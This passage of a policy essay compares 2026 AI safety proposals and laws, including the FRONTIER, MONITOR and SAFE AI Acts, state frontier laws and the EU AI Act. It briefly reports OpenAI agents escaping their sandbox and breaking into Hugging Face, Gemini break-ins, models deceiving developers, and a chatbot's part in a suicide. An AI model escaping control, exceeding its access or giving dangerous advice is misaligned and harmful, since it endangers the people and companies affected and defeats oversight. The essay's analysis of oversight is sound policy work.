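Marcus proposed a mixture of the two in a PBS interview on 31 August. He said that finance firms must follow best practices that change over time, or they are in violation. AI companies would similarly have to monitor their agents and use the best available sandboxes, and would face criminal liability if they failed to do so and caused harm. With written standards, courts would not have to decide from scratch what a careful company does. The threat of prison could also deter an executive whose company could never pay for the disaster it risks. However, prosecutors must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and for serious crimes they usually have to show that someone acted knowingly or recklessly. OpenAI's on-call staff may have been careless when they judged in June that the test could continue, but it is hard to imagine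 a jury convicting one of them.

### The comparison with aviation

Marcus argued that aviation has both regulation and liability, and needs both. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of a new airliner before it can carry passengers. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes. It can't write rules or fine anyone, and by law its conclusions can't be used in damages suits, which makes it easier for people to tell investigators what went wrong. Victims' families can still sue the airline and the manufacturer using other evidence.

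When one part of a regulatory system fails, the others can limit the damage. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after bad sensor readings led the flight-control software to push the nose down repeatedly. The part that failed was the FAA's design approval, which left much of the checking to Boeing's own employees and relied on the company more than the other parts did. Investigators then traced the cause, the FAA grounded the aircraft for 20 months while Boeing fixed it, and Boeing paid the families compensation.

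A chatbot's part in a death is easier to miss than a plane crash, and with no flight recorder, it may be known only to people who read the dead person's messages. An airliner, like a drug, also has a more settled purpose and design than a model. Engineers can calculate the load that will break its wing, but nobody can yet calculate which conversation will make a model give dangerous advice. Nor can any regulator ground every copy of an open-weight model the way the FAA can ground an airliner. Aviation is a good argument for investigating incidents independently, which AI companies could accept now, but it gives less support to the idea that a regulator could certify a model as safe.

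Aviation also shows that liability can do harm. American production of small aircraft collapsed in the 1980s. Manufacturers blamed lawsuits, among other things, and in 1994 Congress barred most suits over small aircraft more than 18 years old.

Regulation can also displace liability. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that patients generally can't sue under state law over the safety of a medical device's approved design if the device went through the FDA's most thorough form of approval. An AI law that copied this model could block the lawsuits Marcus wants to keep. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) relies on liability for severe harms, with no blanket exemption, to create consequences for companies that breach their other duties. Munis (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had backed opposing bills in Illinois on what should happen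 when AI goes terribly wrong.

### The main proposals and laws

Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

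Three bills stood out by December. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. The table compares them with the other main proposals and with existing laws.

| Proposal or law | Who decides | What triggers review | Power to block | Status in early December 2026 |
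|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Commerce Department, with licensed private verifiers | Training a model above a computing threshold, with more checks for the largest developers | Yes, in an emergency | House bill, revised since July; not passed |
| MONITOR Act | New Commerce regulator, relying on independent verifiers | A planned release | Yes; no release without approval | Introduced in the Senate on 3 December |
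| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators and the Commerce Secretary | Planned use inside or outside the company | Yes | Discussion draft of 2 December |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Congress, through the ban itself, and a new federal department | Superintelligence or listed "precursor" traits | Yes, by outright ban | Introduced in September; not passed |
| Amodei's November plan | Government, with outside testers and evaluators inside companies | Risky training, and models much stronger than the last | Yes, including training | Outline for a law, not a bill |
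| California's SB 53 | The company, which reports to the state | Developing a frontier model | No | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The company, under a new state office | Developing a frontier model | No | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The company, with outside auditors from 2028 | Developing a frontier model | No | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
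| EU AI Act | The European Commission, for general-purpose models | Selling or offering a model in the EU, with more duties for the most powerful | Yes | Partly in force |

Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the original version, under which any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years must also hire a licensed verification organisation, which can see their unredacted records at any time. The verifier judges whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk,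 much like the safety case Marcus described to the Senate. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development or use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and up to 90 days on a final one. The company can challenge the order, and the Secretary must justify it.

The summary defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. This excludes deaths that happen one at a time, even if a chatbot contributed to one suicide a week for ten years.

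The MONITOR Act goes further by requiring approval before every release of an advanced model. Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced it on 3 December, according to his press release, carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. OpenAI, for example, launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress. OpenAI's agents happened to get back onto the internet the same day, before the break-in at Hugging Face, so a review of the planned launch could have gone smoothly and missed the real trouble elsewhere in the company.

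The SAFE AI Act draft comes closest to addressing that problem. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies themselves use them. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people or companies, which fits the Hugging Face incident quite well. It is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy. Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes her calling it "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

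The draft would also let the government limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require meaningful human oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues think this would allow a ban on fully automated AI research. But most of the measures would not take effect for 18 months, so a law passed in early 2027 would not fully apply until the second half of 2028. The Secretary's emergency powers would begin almost immediately and may matter more than the other measures.

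Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, would go much further. Their bill would outlaw superintelligence and systems with listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). A ban on precursors can cover products that people already use, as the headline suggests. In November, Casar said his priority for the next Congress was a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

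Amodei set out his own plan on 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He called for compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies and a government power to block risky training. The accord he had signed two months earlier gave no one outside the company such a power. He also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one, but he still opposed a general pause.

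### What the states and the EU already require

The state laws rely mainly on disclosure, which was partly a retreat from stricter proposals. California's governor vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024, and Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that several states then shifted their attention from liability to transparency. SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. The RAISE Act sets a 72-hour reporting deadline, and Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits.

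None of the three state laws lets the state stop a release, and their penalties are small for companies of this size. IAPP's *A view from DC* notes that the state laws cap penalties at $1 million to $3 million, whereas the federal draft behind the FRONTIER Act would allow $1 million per violation per day. Under the federal draft, a company that reported an incident 120 days late, about as long as Google took to disclose Gemini's break-ins, might owe up to $120 million.

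The EU's AI Act has the widest reach. Since August 2025, makers of general-purpose models have had to document them, and makers of the most powerful models have also had to assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. The Act doesn't cover systems that countries use only for military or national security purposes. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the separate duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, to December 2027 and August 2028.

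### The test Marcus helped to write

In May 2026, Sonnenfeld, Marcus and Henriques (2026), in *The U.S. has 1,200 AI bills and no good test*, proposed a way to judge such rules. Jeffrey Sonnenfeld is a management professor at Yale. Their test has three stages:

- Replace "AI" with "software" in the bill. If existing law already deals with the harm, an agency should explain how that law applies, and nobody needs a new one.
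- Weigh the bill's effects on harm, on national security and infrastructure, on innovation, and on the gap between large companies and their rivals.
- Check the design. Does the rule fall on whoever can prevent the harm? Would the harm happen anyway, for instance through open-source models? Can lawmakers revise the rule as the technology changes? Can the agency enforce it?

They concluded that compulsory approval of frontier models, as people were then discussing it, failed on three of the design questions because most harms arise when people use a model, open-source models fall outside the system, and no federal agency could do the evaluations. They thought a narrower version would pass if it covered only offensive hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

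This is awkward for Marcus because the article notes that he proposed FDA-style review to the Senate in 2023. He and his co-authors also praised an arrangement in which Anthropic voluntarily shared a dangerous model with defenders before any public release. A month later, Sawyer (2026), in *The White House’s shambolic AI policy*, reposted a newsletter in which Marcus complained that the president's order on testing was too weak because it was voluntary, and too narrow because it focused on cybersecurity. He could hold these positions consistently if he favours a narrow compulsory review now and a wider one once an agency can handle it. But he hasn't explained this clearly, and critics could fairly quote the article against him.

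The SAFE AI Act meets the test fairly well for accidents inside AI companies. Existing law leaves a gap, because the main federal hacking statute punishes people who break in intentionally and nobody at OpenAI intended to. The draft applies to the company that can prevent the harm, and an open-source model elsewhere would not have broken out of OpenAI's sandbox instead. The article's claim that most harms arise in deployment looked stronger in May than after the break-in two months later, which happened during testing. The draft does worse against deliberate attacks, because criminals can switch to models it doesn't cover.

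The main doubt about all three bills is whether they can be enforced. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* puts the budget of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing body, at $15 million. If the center did nothing but watch the roughly five frontier companies, it would have $3 million for each. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the July bill created its regulator in a single line of the definitions. The ban on superintelligence would be even harder to enforce, because officials would have to recognise a precursor before anyone knows what superintelligence looks like.

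Limits on companion chatbots for minors pass the test more easily, and Sonnenfeld and colleagues named them as a good subject for narrow state laws. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbot operators to keep a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and people harmed by a violation can sue. One weakness of the test is that a wrongful-death suit counts as existing law that addresses the harm, even though it can be brought only after someone has died.

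### Four harms against the rules

The table gives guesses about whether each rule would plausibly have helped with four kinds of harm if it had been in force at the time. The guesses for the bills are rougher, because regulators would fill in many of the details.

| Rule | Chatbot user's suicide | Escaped company agent | False intelligence report | Attack using an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
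| Lawsuits under existing law | Yes, but afterwards | Perhaps, afterwards | No | Unlikely |
| State companion-chatbot laws | Yes | No | No | No |
| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | No | Perhaps | No | Unlikely |
| EU AI Act | Perhaps | Unlikely | No | Perhaps, for the most powerful models |
| FRONTIER Act | No | Yes, at least a report | No | Only for new models |
| MONITOR Act | Only if reviewers test for it | Unlikely | No | Only for new models |
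| SAFE AI Act | Only if the standards cover it | Yes | No | Only for new models |
| Superintelligence ban | Unlikely | Probably | No | Not for existing models |
| Amodei's plan | Unlikely | Probably | No | Only for new models |

The frontier bills mostly address disasters, so they would do little for someone like Adam Raine. Companion-chatbot laws would do more, and they don't need a new federal agency. DLA Piper's *US Federal* notes that even the June draft of the federal bill, which would have overridden the state frontier laws, would have left companion-chatbot laws in place.

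Whether OpenAI had to report the escaped agent depends on how each law defines an incident. SB 53 was already in force in July, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the state laws generally count an event as a critical safety incident only if it causes actual harm, such as death, injury or property loss, or if the model deceives its developer. OpenAI may therefore have had no duty to report the break-in to California. The July version of the FRONTIER Act lists "loss of control" without requiring an injury, so OpenAI would have had to report the break-in under that version. A report after the event would not have stopped the agents, though evaluators inside the company might have questioned the decision to carry on after the June alert.

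Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) announced another bill, which would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems. It would probably have made little difference in this case, because OpenAI could already shut its agents down but didn't know that it needed to.

None of the rules would have covered the false report about the Chinese ship. The EU's rules exempt military systems, and the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. A military rule about verifying AI output would fit this case better.

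Open-weight models are the hardest case for all of these laws. Review before release could stop an American company from publishing a dangerous model, but foreign developers can ignore it, and it can't recall the cheap open models that attackers used in the autumn. Against foreign models and those already released, governments have to rely mainly on the victims' defences.

### Innovation, large companies and China

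Opponents of review before release worry mainly that it would slow useful technology. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argued that lawmakers should focus on how a system behaves in practice and rely on continuous evaluation instead of tests before deployment. It also argued that clear rules can increase trust and adoption. This is a sensible case for monitoring, but Marcus has asked for both monitoring and review since 2023, and some failures are too serious to discover only after release.

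Sonnenfeld and colleagues add that strict rules can drive companies away, and mention that Elon Musk cited California law when he moved SpaceX and X to Texas. But that law dealt with what schools tell parents about their children's gender identity, so the example isn't evidence of the effects of regulating AI.

The second objection is that big companies will turn the rules to their advantage. Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The fear is reasonable, and Marcus shares it. He warned senators about it in 2023, and he and his co-authors raised it again in *Fortune* as an objection to compulsory approval. High thresholds partly address this fear. A start-up with $100 million in revenue would escape the FRONTIER Act's verification duty, so the heaviest costs would fall on the incumbents. But thresholds don't stop those incumbents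 from influencing the regulator. Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* argues for independent verifiers, but its writer helped to invent them. Private verifiers raise the same doubts about independence as the accord's auditors. The July bill at least has Congress's own auditors report each year on whether verifiers are independent of the industry.

The third objection is competition with China, and its strength depends on whether delays accumulate. If American companies are six months ahead and every release has to wait 30 days for review while research continues, their lead in released products falls to five months and stays there. But if each wait also holds up the next model, four generations in a row with a 75-day wait would add 300 days of delay, more than the whole lead. Review before release is therefore much easier to defend against this objection than Amodei's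 waiting period, unless China agrees to something similar. Amodei would reply that a lead is worth little if nobody can control the models, and he would be right if the risk is as high as he thinks.

### Trump's changing position

President Trump moved somewhat towards regulation in the autumn, but inconsistently. On 14 September he dismissed fears that AI would destroy humanity, according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Two weeks later he signed the accord. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

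These statements are consistent if he accepts some safeguards but wants to decide on them himself, and his administration's actions suggest that he does. The administration asked OpenAI to limit a release though no law required approval, and by early December its Super Intelligence Force had told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, Hashim and colleagues reported. This is progress, because the accord had set no such date. But the deadline rests on the administration's wishes, so it can disappear as easily as Biden's executive order did.

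Fortune (2026) reported in June that states were regulating AI more and more, six months after Trump warned them not to. Winning support in Congress for overriding state laws had also become harder, even among conservatives. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called it a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Trahan dropped the override when she revised the FRONTIER Act, but Obernolte, her original Republican partner, had not signed on to the new version.

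All the pending bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Hashim and colleagues expect Democrats to control Congress from then, which should make hearings and votes easier to get. Trump could still veto whatever passes, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.
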